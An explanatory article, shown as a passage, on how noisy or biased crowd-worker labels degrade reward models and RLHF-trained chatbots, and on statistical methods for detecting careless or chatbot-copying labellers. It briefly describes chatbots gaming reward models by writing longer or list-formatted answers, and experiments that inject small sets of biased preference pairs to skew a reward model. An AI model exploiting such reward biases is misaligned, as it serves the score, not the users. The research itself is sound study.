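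## Experiments on models trained with bad labels

AI companies do not publish how many bad labels are in their training data, but researchers can train models on data with known errors and measure the harm, which varies widely. An image classifier learned to read handwritten digits even when almost nine in ten of its labels were wrong. In another experiment, about a hundred slanted comparisons in a set of more than 70,000 changed which answers a reward model scored highly. Much of the difference comes from whether the errors cancel out.

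### Random and systematic errors

Many reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. As Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, set it out, the probability that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. If a share *p* of people prefer answer A to answer B, then

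ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = score of A − score of B.

The left-hand side is called the log-odds. It is zero when people are evenly split, and it grows as they agree more.

Suppose 80% of careful workers prefer A. The score gap should then be ln(80/20), or 1.39. If 30% of all workers choose at random, half of those choose A, so the observed share is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 71%. The gap falls to 0.90, about 35% less, but A still scores higher. Random choices move every result towards 50% but never past it, so with enough comparisons they cannot reverse the careful workers' majority.

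Now suppose the careless 30% always pick the longer answer, and B is longer. Only careful workers choose A, and they do so 80% of the time, so A's share is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, and the gap falls by 83%, to 0.24. If careful workers had split 70 to 30, A's share would be 49% and B would win. Buying more comparisons from the same workers would make that wrong result more certain.

When the better answer is also the longer one, these workers raise its share from 80% to 86%, which exaggerates its lead. Their errors are systematic because they favor the longer answer. A reward model trained on many such comparisons can fit both patterns by adding points for length, and a chatbot trained to score highly can then raise its score by writing more.

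Random choices still do some harm, especially to the clearest judgements. If 30% of workers choose at random, half of them, or 15% of all workers, pick the worse answer however bad it is. Suppose 99% of careful workers reject an answer that contains dangerous medical advice. The gap should be 4.6, but the random choices cut it to 1.7, a loss of 63%.

### Early experiments on labelling

In one of the first tests, *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) had MTurk workers rate 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were. The 7,000 ratings cost $2. Individual workers agreed with experts less than experts agreed with one another, but on average it took four workers' combined ratings to match one expert. The number ranged from two for anger to nine for surprise, and for fear even ten workers were not enough.

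The team then trained a simple program that scored a new headline by averaging the scores of its words. When the program learned from one set of workers' ratings, its predictions correlated at 0.137 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.122 when it learned from a single expert. Averaging ten sets of workers' ratings raised the correlation to 0.191. Snow and colleagues suggest that each expert had personal biases, and that such biases partly averaged out in a set of ratings from several workers. The result comes from MTurk's early years, and the program predicted emotions poorly whichever ratings it learned from.

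A requester who can afford one more label can use it on a new item or relabel an old one. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, compared these choices by training decision trees, which classify items through a series of simple questions, on 12 datasets with randomly flipped labels. In two of their examples, repeat labels helped more when labels were 60% accurate and the requester already had 100 items, while new items helped more when labels were 80% accurate and the requester had only 50 items. When obtaining an item cost three times as much as labelling it, and labels were 60% accurate, buying five labels per item beat buying one on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other.

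Sheng and colleagues expected real workers' errors to be correlated, unlike the ones they had simulated, which would make repeat labels worth less.

*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) tested far higher rates of random error. Neural networks learned to recognise handwritten digits from data with up to 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one, and the best network still got more than 90% of new digits right. On photographs, which are harder to classify, accuracy reached about 85% across ten categories with ten random labels per correct one. With a much larger set of categories and five random labels per correct one, the network's top five guesses included the right category more than 70% of the time.

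The digit result is possible because the right label is still the most common one, and the errors are spread evenly over nine wrong ones. A random label is right one time in ten, so if images of a 7 have 101 labels, one correct and 100 random, about 11 of the labels are 7 and about 10 are each of the other digits. The team also made some wrong digits more common than others, with 20 noisy labels for every correct one. Accuracy barely changed until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one, and then it fell sharply. Systematic errors have the same effect in the Bradley-Terry example when they reduce A's share to 49%.

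*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that certain networks eventually learn the best possible rule if fewer than (*K* − 1)/*K* of the labels are wrong, where *K* is the number of possible labels and errors are spread evenly among the wrong ones. The limit is 90% for ten digits but only 50% for preference data, which records choices between two answers.

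The proof assumes unlimited data, and Rolnick and colleagues added random labels without removing correct ones. But a requester with a fixed budget loses a good answer for every bad one she pays for. In their digit experiments, reaching 90% accuracy took about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Those are totals of about 22,000 and 510,000 labels, so the noisier data would cost about 23 times as much at the same price per label.

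### Models that learn workers' habits

Systematic patterns can also come from good workers. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three datasets of worker-written questions or sentences. In one, OpenBookQA, 84 people wrote 5,457 science questions, and one person wrote 24% of them. The researchers trained BERT-base, a language model with about 110 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), to answer the questions.

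When Geva and colleagues gave the model the identity of each question's writer, its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4%. The model could also identify the most productive writer fairly reliably from the text alone. Its accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower on questions by writers who were not in the training data than on a random selection of questions.

Results on the other two datasets were mixed. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell by up to 10 points for some groups of new writers and rose for others. On MNLI, which has about 400,000 sentence pairs written by 380 workers, the largest drop was about 5 points.

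To check whether new writers had written harder questions, the team moved some of a productive writer's questions into the training data and tested the model on the rest. Scores quickly rose by 10 to 20 percentage points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which suggests that the cause was the writer's habits rather than harder questions. Accuracy barely changed on MNLI.

Requesters often choose a small group of workers because they do good work. Keeping them in one of Ipeirotis's "golden cages" may therefore prevent spam, but the requester may end up training a model on those few people's habits. If the same people also write the test questions, the model's knowledge of their habits will raise its score, and the requester may mistake that for skill.

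### Random errors in preference data

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how wrong preference labels affect the model trained on them. They trained one version of a 770-million-parameter language model to summarise Reddit posts and another to give helpful replies in conversation. Each version generated eight answers to every prompt, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. An 11-billion-parameter model chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers treated these choices as correct and then corrupted some of them.

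They trained the smaller model further on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. They measured success by the win rate, which is how often the larger model preferred the newly trained version's answer to the original's.

When fewer than 30% of the preferences were wrong, each 10-point increase in the error rate lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly when 45% of the preferences were wrong. At 50%, the preferences carried no information, and training made the model worse.

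These percentages are the share of wrong choices, not the share of careless workers. Workers who click at random are right half the time, so if everyone else made no mistakes, 80% of workers would have to click at random for 40% of the choices to be wrong. By this measure, a company could tolerate a lot of random clicking before its chatbot got much worse.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the 321,600 comparisons in HH-RLHF, a human-labelled dataset from Anthropic, are noisy. Random clicking alone could produce that figure only if 78% of the workers clicked at random, so much of the estimated noise probably has another source, such as honest disagreement about which of two similarly good responses is better.

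Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of error: choices flipped at random, errors that were more likely when two answers were close in quality, and random mistakes added to the larger model's scores. At the same error rate, all three did about the same harm, and the researchers concluded that the rate mattered more than the type. But none consistently favoured one sort of answer, so the experiment did not test systematic errors.

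They also tried training only on pairs that the larger model rated far apart in quality. This helped with the last two kinds of error but not with random flips, which were just as common among these pairs. The test favored this method because the model that selected the pairs also determined the correct labels, and a real requester has no such model.

Experiments on larger models have mostly also used artificial errors. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports on reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The training labels recorded which answer people preferred and how strongly, on a seven-point scale. The researchers replaced some of these labels with random ones and tested the models on a standard benchmark, where guessing would score about 50%.

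| Labels replaced at random | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| None | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 72.2% |
| All | 53.2% |

In another test, the researchers moved labels one step up or down the scale. The score was 82.8% when they moved a quarter of the labels and 84.6% when they moved all of them, so differences of a couple of points may be due to chance. Moves up and down were equally likely, so they largely cancelled out, although *Beyond Binary Preferences* calls these errors a "systematic shift".

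*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters. The researchers labelled individual answers as good or bad instead of comparing pairs, and made errors more likely on some answers than on others. A bigger model helped only a little. On a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, a Llama reward model trained on the noisy labels scored 0.635 with 8 billion parameters and 0.673 with 70 billion. Using a small set of clean labels to estimate and correct the errors helped more, raising the 8-billion-parameter model's score to 0.776.

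The team then used its reward models to train two chatbots with 8 billion parameters each. On a test of how safely the chatbots handled harmful requests, correcting the labels raised one's score from 0.665 to 0.794 and the other's from 0.522 to 0.696, so the label errors had evidently affected the chatbots. Because the main comparison does not include chatbots trained with entirely clean labels, it does not show how much of the damage the correction repaired.

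Careless workers may do more harm when they write answer keys than when they label preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model solves problems and earns a reward when its answer matches the one in an answer key. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested keys that contained wrong answers and found no safe error rate. Even error rates of 20% to 30% measurably reduced accuracy. When half the answers were wrong, several improved training methods still produced models 3.1% to 7.3% less accurate than those trained by the ordinary method on clean data.

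### Systematic errors in preference data

The standard way to simulate bad preferences is to randomly flip a fixed share of the pairs, according to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026). Fewer experiments have tested errors that are biased in one direction, and their results are more worrying.

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B to prefer lists. They started with 71,600 comparisons, from which they had removed every answer that contained a list. They then added pairs of answers that differed only in whether they used a list, and always marked the answer with the list as better. They tested the model on 200 new pairs of the same kind.

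| Added pairs, relative to the original data | Approximate number | How often the list scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 100 | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 250 | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 500 | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 1,000 | 79.5% |

In a similar test with bold text, added pairs that made up 0.7% of the data raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. These results exaggerate what a few biased workers could do to ordinary data, because the researchers had removed all other examples of the format and nothing contradicted the added pairs. In ordinary data, careful workers would sometimes reject a list because the answer was wrong, and the reward model could also learn from those choices.

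Zhang and colleagues then trained chatbots with these reward models. After training, the chatbots used more lists and bold text, but so did one trained with the original reward model, which had no added bias. The original chatbot already tended to use both formats. The experiment shows that training can amplify a preference for a format, but the added pairs did not cause all of the increase.

Real preference data shows similar biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data of four reward models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters. When only one of the two answers was structured, for example as a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

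To see what the models had learned, the team wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, jargon or vagueness, and asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated features, with a correlation of −0.12 between a feature and their choices, compared with +0.36 for a strong reward model. The reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time on vague and jargon-filled answers, but only about 15% of the time on structured answers, because people liked those too. Labels that favor a feature can therefore reflect a real preference for it.

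The team then added training pairs in which the exaggerated answer was labeled as worse. Disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, which is evidence that changing the labels can reduce such biases. But the original training data came from several sources, and the study does not show whether careless workers caused the bias.

The same uncertainty applies to length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several studies in which people tended to choose the longer answer, and one in which training greatly amplified a slight preference for longer answers. But longer answers are sometimes better. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, describes a weaker pattern, in which people favoured the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large. Workers who always picked the longer answer, as in the Bradley-Terry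 example, would not produce this pattern.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that inconsistent answers in two preference datasets leaned in particular directions instead of cancelling out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a worker's state during a session could also bias the labels, and that this bias could persist in the reward model.

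Workers who secretly let a chatbot choose would probably add systematic errors too. When Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on pairs of answers that differed only in format, it favoured the answer with emojis, or the one with links, about 87% of the time in each case. People's choices in the preference data showed no such preference. *Cheems* reports that GPT-4o tended to pick whichever answer came second, while people showed no significant preference for either position.

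Coyne notes that AI judgements have done about as well as human ones on benchmarks, so training on them might still produce a capable chatbot. None of the experiments described here trained a model on chatbot answers that a requester had mistaken for human ones, so they do not show how much harm such training does.

### From departing workers to a worse model

None of these experiments tested the whole sequence from careful workers leaving to a worse model. The experiments with real workers did not vary who took part, and most of those that varied the error rate used artificial errors.

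| Experiment | Model | Source of the errors | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow and colleagues | Word-scoring program | Real workers | Whatever occurred |
| Sheng and colleagues | Decision trees | Artificial | Random |
| Rolnick and colleagues | Image classifiers | Artificial | Random, or concentrated on certain labels |
| Geva and colleagues | 110-million-parameter language model | Real workers | Personal writing habits |
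| Gao and colleagues | 770-million-parameter language model | Artificial | Three kinds, none leaning one way |
| *Beyond Binary Preferences* | 8-billion-parameter reward model | Artificial | Random, or one step up or down |
| Pan and colleagues | Reward models up to 70 billion parameters, and chatbots with 8 billion | Artificial | More likely on some answers |
| Zhang and colleagues | 8-billion-parameter reward model and chatbot | Artificial | Towards lists or bold text |
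| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Reward models from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters | Existing preference data | Towards structure and jargon |

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) links more of the steps between worker incentives and the quality of the finished AI model, but only in theory. In its mathematical model, a worker judges each comparison carefully with a certain probability and otherwise chooses at random. Workers can change that probability in response to how the company assesses and rewards them. The paper reproduces the results of Gao and colleagues to illustrate the effect on the finished AI model. The paper covers workers who slack off but not workers who leave, and it assumes that careless choices are random.

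A direct test could extend the pay experiment suggested earlier, in which groups see different advertised rates but everyone who accepts gets the higher one. The experimenter would train a model on each group's answers and compare the results.

Until someone runs such a test, any estimate has to combine separate results. If 60 of the 90 careful workers in the earlier example leave and all 10 careless ones stay, the careless share rises from 10% to 25%. Assuming that everyone does the same amount of work, careful workers make no mistakes and careless ones click at random, the share of wrong choices rises from 5% to 12.5%. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, an increase of that size would have lowered the win rate by less than about 8 points.

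The result is worse if the careless workers always pick the longer answer. Before the departures, they could outvote the careful workers only if those workers preferred the shorter answer by less than five to four. The departures raised that limit to two to one.

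## How filters find bad responses

Written answers, such as survey comments, give filters several clues to poor quality, including how long the worker took, what the text resembles and how it reads. A "yes" or "no" label in training data gives almost none, so filters for labels compare each worker's answers with known answers, other people's answers or a trained model's predictions.

### Written answers

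The simplest filter measures the time between a worker accepting a task and submitting it, and flags anything faster than a minimum the requester sets. A fast reader might cover 400 words a minute, so a worker who rates a 600-word article after 40 seconds probably did not read it. The requester can also set the minimum from the data, for example at half the median time, but this works badly when most workers rush. If 60% of workers spend about 40 seconds on the task, the median is also about 40 seconds, and a 20-second minimum catches none of them.

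Workers can also pass a minimum-time check by waiting, and the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using chatbots were no faster than the rest.

A duplicate filter compares all the answers, each labeled with its writer's ID. The requester first looks for exact matches, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. To find near matches, a program can split each answer into overlapping three-word sequences, then divide the number of sequences two answers share by the number of different sequences across the two. "The headline needs to be shorter" and "The headline needs to be clearer" each contain four sequences. They share three of the five different sequences, so their similarity is 0.6. The 4,000 comments on the news articles make about 8 million pairs, which a computer can check quickly.

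Matching text within one worker's answers exposes people who paste the same comment everywhere, and matches between accounts may show that one person controls several. But short honest answers often match too, and this check misses reworded copies. For example, "Make the title briefer" shares no three-word sequence with either comment about the headline. A worker can have a chatbot reword every answer with no extra effort.

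Relevance filters compare an answer with the question. A program turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, either by counting words or by using a language model that gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. For an answer's vector **a** and a question's vector **q**, the usual measure of similarity is

**a** · **q** / (|**a**| |**q**|),

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they have nothing in common. The requester then reads or removes the answers with the lowest scores. This catches "ok nice", but with word counts it also flags "Cut the first half", which may be the best advice anyone gave. "The writer could improve the article by writing it better" scores well because it repeats the question. A comment written by a chatbot will nearly always be relevant.

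AI-text detectors look for signs of a chatbot in the text itself. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes three approaches. The first is watermarking, in which a developer builds hidden patterns into a chatbot's output for a program to find later. The second uses statistical tests to check whether the words follow patterns typical of a language model. The third is a trained classifier, like the one in the summarising experiment. A watermark helps only if the worker's chatbot adds one, and the other two methods can mistake conventional human prose for a chatbot's. Keystroke logs can provide separate evidence that text came from elsewhere. But these detectors are of little use for multiple-choice answers, because a chatbot's "yes" looks the same as a person's.

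### Gold questions and majority votes

For labels, the most direct test is a set of gold questions with a pass mark, but a short test misclassifies many workers. With ten gold questions and a pass mark of 80%, a worker who answers by flipping a coin passes about 5% of the time, and one who typically gets 90% of such questions right fails about 7% of the time. With twenty questions, these figures fall to 0.6% and 4%, but the requester pays for twice as many answers she already knows.

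The mix of correct answers also matters. If 80% of the gold photographs contain a pedestrian, a worker who always says yes passes the same test without looking. Gold questions also do little to catch a worker whose chatbot can answer them correctly, and they do not exist for matters of opinion.

A requester without known answers can find the most common label for each photograph and drop the workers who agree with it least often. This works as long as the majority is usually right. Suppose five careful workers, each right 80% of the time, label photographs that contain no pedestrian. Their majority is wrong about 6% of the time. If four spammers who always say "yes" join them, a single mistake by a careful worker gives "yes" a majority, and the result is wrong 67% of the time. On those photographs, the filter counts the spammers as accurate and penalizes the careful workers who correctly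 said "no".

Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) point out in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* that removing the worker who disagrees most always raises agreement among the rest, however good that person's work was. Filtering this way therefore has no natural stopping point until only one worker remains.

### Weighting workers by their reliability

A requester who knows how accurate her workers are can do better than give each of them one vote. Suppose one worker who is 90% accurate says that a photograph contains a pedestrian, while two who are 60% accurate say it doesn't. Before anyone answered, both possibilities were equally likely. The accurate worker is nine times as likely to say yes if there is a pedestrian as if there isn't (0.9/0.1). Each of the others favours "no" by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The odds of "yes" are therefore

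9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4.

That is a probability of 80%, although the majority says no.

Usually, though, nobody knows how accurate the workers are. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the workers' error rates and the true answers together. They were writing about medical records, where several observers may record the same fact differently and nobody can check which record is right. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and its Variants* (2016) calls their model the most popular in crowdsourcing research.

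The input is a table of who gave which label to which item. For each worker *j*, the method estimates *e*ⱼ(*k* | *c*), the chance that the worker answers *k* when the true label is *c*. It also estimates *p*(*c*), the share of items whose true label is *c*. It then works as follows:

1. Take the majority label of each item as a first guess at the truth.
2. Treat the guesses as correct. Set *p*(*c*) to the share of items with the guess *c*. Among the items with that guess that worker *j* labelled, set *e*ⱼ(*k* | *c*) to the share that the worker labelled *k*.
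3. For each item and each possible label *c*, multiply *p*(*c*) by *e*ⱼ(*k* | *c*) for every worker who labelled the item, where *k* is that worker's answer. Divide the results by their sum, so that they become probabilities that add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities in place of the guesses, until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose a crowd has labelled 100 photographs and, by majority vote, 50 of them show pedestrians. Ann said yes for 45 of these 50 and no for 45 of the other 50, so step 2 estimates her accuracy at 90% for both groups. Ben and Carl each matched the majority on 30 of the 50 photographs in each group, so their estimated accuracy is 60%. On one photograph that only these three labelled, Ann said yes and Ben and Carl said no. The first guess was "no", but step 3 gives "yes" a probability of 80%, as in the calculation above.

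In the next round, this photograph counts as 0.8 of a "yes" and 0.2 of a "no". If no other photograph changed, Ann's accuracy on photographs without pedestrians would rise from 90% (45/50) to 91.5% (45/49.2), while Ben's and Carl's would fall from 60% to 59.3%. Her next answers would then count slightly more and theirs slightly less.

Dawid and Skene called their procedure "slow but sure". *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) speeds it up by choosing the most probable answer to each question in every round instead of keeping the probabilities. Each round of the original method fits the observed answers at least as well as the last, but the method can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones and not the best overall. If the first majority votes are mostly wrong, later rounds may make the wrong answers look more certain.

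The estimates also need many answers from each worker. Raykar and Yu note in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks* that crowds often include many people who label only a few items. In one of their datasets, 76 people labelled 462 items about the order of events, but the median worker labelled only 16. Raykar and Yu recalculated each worker's score on 100 random resamples of the data and ranked workers by the low end of their range of scores, so that nobody ranked highly because of a few lucky answers.

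### Scoring spammers

Accuracy is a poor guide to who is spamming when one answer is much more common than the other. If 95% of photographs contain a pedestrian, a worker who always says yes is 95% accurate. Raykar and Yu therefore built their score for yes-or-no tasks from two rates. Sensitivity is the share of true yeses that a worker labels yes, and specificity is the share of true noes that the worker labels no. The score is

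(sensitivity + specificity − 1)².

The worker who always says yes has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so the score is 0. A coin flipper has 0.5 for both and also scores 0. Someone who is 90% accurate on both kinds of photograph scores 0.8², or 0.64. Someone who is right only 10% of the time on both, perhaps because they confused the two buttons, also scores 0.64. The high score makes sense because a requester can get useful labels by reversing that person's answers, as the Dawid-Skene method does automatically.

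In *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (2012), Raykar and Yu turned the score into a filter called SpEM. It runs a version of the Dawid-Skene procedure that initially treats every worker as a suspected spammer. With each round, the suspicion weakens for workers whose answers carry information and grows for the others. When it passes a threshold for a worker, SpEM removes that worker and estimates the labels again. SpEM can also use the known answers to gold questions if the requester has them.

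In a simulation with five good workers, up to 100 spammers and 100 items, SpEM found almost 90% of the spammers, compared with about 40% for the ordinary procedure. The gap is little evidence about the quality of the ordinary procedure's estimates, because it depends on the cutoff Raykar and Yu chose. They counted a worker as a spammer if the estimated sensitivity and specificity added up to between 0.95 and 1.05. With 50 items of each kind, a worker who flipped a coin would fall in that range only about 38% of the time, even if the requester knew every true answer. SpEM's final labels were only slightly more accurate than the ordinary procedure's. When one of the two answers was rare, majority voting seemed to do better than both methods, because there were too few examples to estimate how well workers recognised that answer.

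MACE, Hovy and colleagues' method, uses a simpler model of cheating, in which a worker either tries and gives the right answer, or spams and follows a personal habit such as always picking the first option. MACE estimates the share of items on which each worker tries. For yes-or-no tasks, this share equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so Raykar and Yu's score is its square. MACE treats a worker who is 90% accurate on both kinds of photograph as someone who tries on 80% of them and flips a coin on the rest.

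MACE assumes that people who try are always right. Hovy and colleagues concede that this is a simplification, but it seems to do little harm. They tested MACE on three datasets from Snow and colleagues, each labelled by both MTurk workers and experts. The best version's estimates of how far to trust each worker correlated at 0.90 or 0.91 with the workers' true accuracy, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for simple agreement with other workers. The labels themselves improved less. On whether one sentence follows from another, MACE got 93% right and majority voting 90%. On the other two tasks the difference was one point or nothing, because most of the workers were good. MACE can also leave out the items with the least certain answers. When it answered only the most certain 75% of the sentence questions, it got 98% right.

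### Labels that a trained model disputes

All the methods for comparing workers need several people to label the same item. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a method that can find suspect labels when each item has only one label and nobody recorded who gave it. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang first split the data into parts, train a model on all but one, and use it to predict the labels of the remaining part. They repeat this until every item has a prediction.

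Next, the requester calculates a threshold for each label, which is the average probability that the model gives to that label among the items that carry it. An item is suspect if the model's probability for a different label reaches that label's threshold. Suppose the threshold is 90% for "pedestrian" and 70% for "empty". A photograph labelled "pedestrian" is then suspect if the model gives "empty" a probability of at least 70%, but one labelled "empty" is suspect only if the model gives "pedestrian" at least 90%. Separate thresholds account for a model being more confident about some labels than others. The requester uses the counts of suspect items to estimate how many labels are wrong, then removes the most likely errors and trains a new model on the rest.

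In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) checked how often such flags are right. They applied confident learning to ten well-known datasets and showed flagged items to five MTurk workers each. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags, with a range from 15 of 100 for handwritten digits to 275 of 307 for sound recordings. Careless checkers would have inflated these figures, because a flag counted as confirmed unless at least three of the five workers chose the original label. A requester who deletes everything that confident learning flags may therefore discard many correct labels.

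Confident learning can also miss errors that follow a pattern, because it assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on an item's true label. If workers always mislabel pedestrians who carry umbrellas, a model trained on their labels can learn the same mistake, and its predictions will then match the wrong labels. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) reviewed 400,000 scanned documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies and found that about 10.5% had the wrong label, ranging from 1.5% of résumés to 31.3% of letters. These labels came with the archive, not from crowd workers. Yet the most accurate model's predictions matched 98.8% of the labels on test documents. If errors are about as common there as in the whole collection, the model must have repeated most of them, and a filter that relied on it would probably miss those errors. The model may have repeated them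 partly because 35% of the test documents had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data. A more powerful model may not help, since Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller found that larger models reproduced systematic errors more than smaller ones did.

### When workers make the same mistakes

Step 3 of the Dawid-Skene method multiplies the workers' probabilities, which is correct only if workers make mistakes independently. Raykar and Yu state this assumption, and MACE makes it too. According to *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), later crowdsourcing methods account for details such as how hard each item is but typically keep the assumption.

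The method can fail when workers consult the same chatbot. Suppose five people label whether each photograph contains a pedestrian, and half of the photographs do. Two workers are careful and 90% accurate. The other three copy the answers of a chatbot that is 80% accurate. The three copyists form a majority, so the first guesses are the chatbot's answers. Step 2 then rates the copyists as 100% accurate. The careful workers match the chatbot when both are right (0.9 × 0.8) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.2), so the method rates them as 74% accurate. Later rounds don't change the guesses, because the two careful workers can't outvote three workers rated as perfect. A requester who set an 80% cut-off would remove the careful workers and keep the copyists.

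If the copyists used different chatbots, the problem would shrink but not disappear. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine AI models from seven developers how one sentence related to another, using questions that 100 people had already answered. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the earlier formula for correlated ratings, the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Models from different developers were nearly as alike as models from the same one.

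Kohli then combined the nine answers. A majority vote matched the human majority on 72.0% of the questions. If the models had made the same number of mistakes, but independently, it would have matched on about 94%. The Dawid-Skene method matched on 70.7%, and on three other sets of questions it was within a percentage point of the majority vote.

Other tests also found that language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors. So as chatbots improve, workers who copy their answers will make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes may be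 harder to find by comparing workers' answers.

### Scoring workers against a chatbot's answers

Zhang, Pang and colleagues address this problem by getting answers from a chatbot themselves. Their method credits workers for agreeing with one another only where the chatbot's answers cannot explain the agreement. It is a form of peer prediction, which scores people by how well their answers predict other people's when nobody knows the truth.

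The requester first has a chatbot answer some or all of the questions and groups the questions by its answer. For each question that a worker answered, she compares the worker's answer with another worker's answer to the same question, and then with that other worker's answer to a different question from the same group. The score is

*T*(same question) − *T*(different question),

averaged over many such comparisons. For yes-or-no tasks, *T* is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. For tasks with more options, *T* is 1 if that pair of answers occurs on the same question more often than chance would produce within the group.

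The five workers from the earlier example show why this helps. Of the photographs for which the chatbot says yes, 80% contain a pedestrian. Two copyists always say yes to these, so they match on the same photograph and on different ones, and score 1 − 1 = 0. The two careful workers match on the same photograph 82% of the time, when both are right or both are wrong. Each says yes to 74% of the group, so on different photographs they match only 0.74² + 0.26², or about 62%, of the time. Their score is 0.20. A copyist and a careful worker match 74% of the time on both the same and different photographs, so they also score 0. Only one of a careful worker's four peers is also careful, so the careful workers now score slightly higher than the copyists, with an average of about 0.05 compared with 0.

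The strongest guarantee requires the requester's chatbot answers to explain everything that the workers' chatbot answers have in common. They did not in the team's tests, because two sets of answers from the same model still resembled each other in ways that a third set could not explain. A weaker guarantee covers workers who either answer a question honestly or don't try, but not those who blend their own judgement with the chatbot's. It requires careful workers' answers to have more in common than chatbot users' answers do, after the requester has accounted for the chatbot's answers. This was generally true when the requester used the same model as the cheating workers.

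To test the method, the team took labels from real workers and replaced some workers with simulated cheats. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% mostly gave the most common label. The table shows the chance that a method scores a real worker above a simulated cheat. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Task | Agreement with others | Dawid-Skene | Peer prediction without a chatbot | New method |
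|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferences between AI answers | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

On the three comment tasks, adding the chatbot's answers raised the score of ordinary peer prediction by only one or two hundredths. The large gain was in preference data, where the Dawid-Skene method did badly. In its worst tenth of trials, Dawid-Skene scored 0.41 or less, so it tended to rank cheats above honest people. The corresponding figure for the new method was 0.77. When all the cheats answered at random or from habit, the older methods often did better than the new one.

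The test favored the new method in one respect, since the simulated cheats and the requester both used GPT-4. A real requester would have to guess which chatbot her workers used. Zhang and colleagues also limit the method to tasks on which people still do better than AI, because careful workers would otherwise be hard to tell from copyists. In the example, if the chatbot were right 98% of the time instead of 80%, two careful workers would score only about 0.03 when compared with each other, because they would rarely both have reason to disagree with it. Failing to catch copyists matters more for preferences than for questions with a right answer, where nearly all the copied labels would be correct.

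### Building reliability into preference training

Most filters clean the labels without changing the training method. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) also use their estimates of workers' reliability during training. Their method, RGPO, starts with the Dawid-Skene procedure. Each comparison has three possible labels: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they are tied. A worker's reliability, *q*, is their estimated accuracy averaged over the three labels. RGPO drops comparisons whose most probable label is a tie and keeps the more probable winner in the others.

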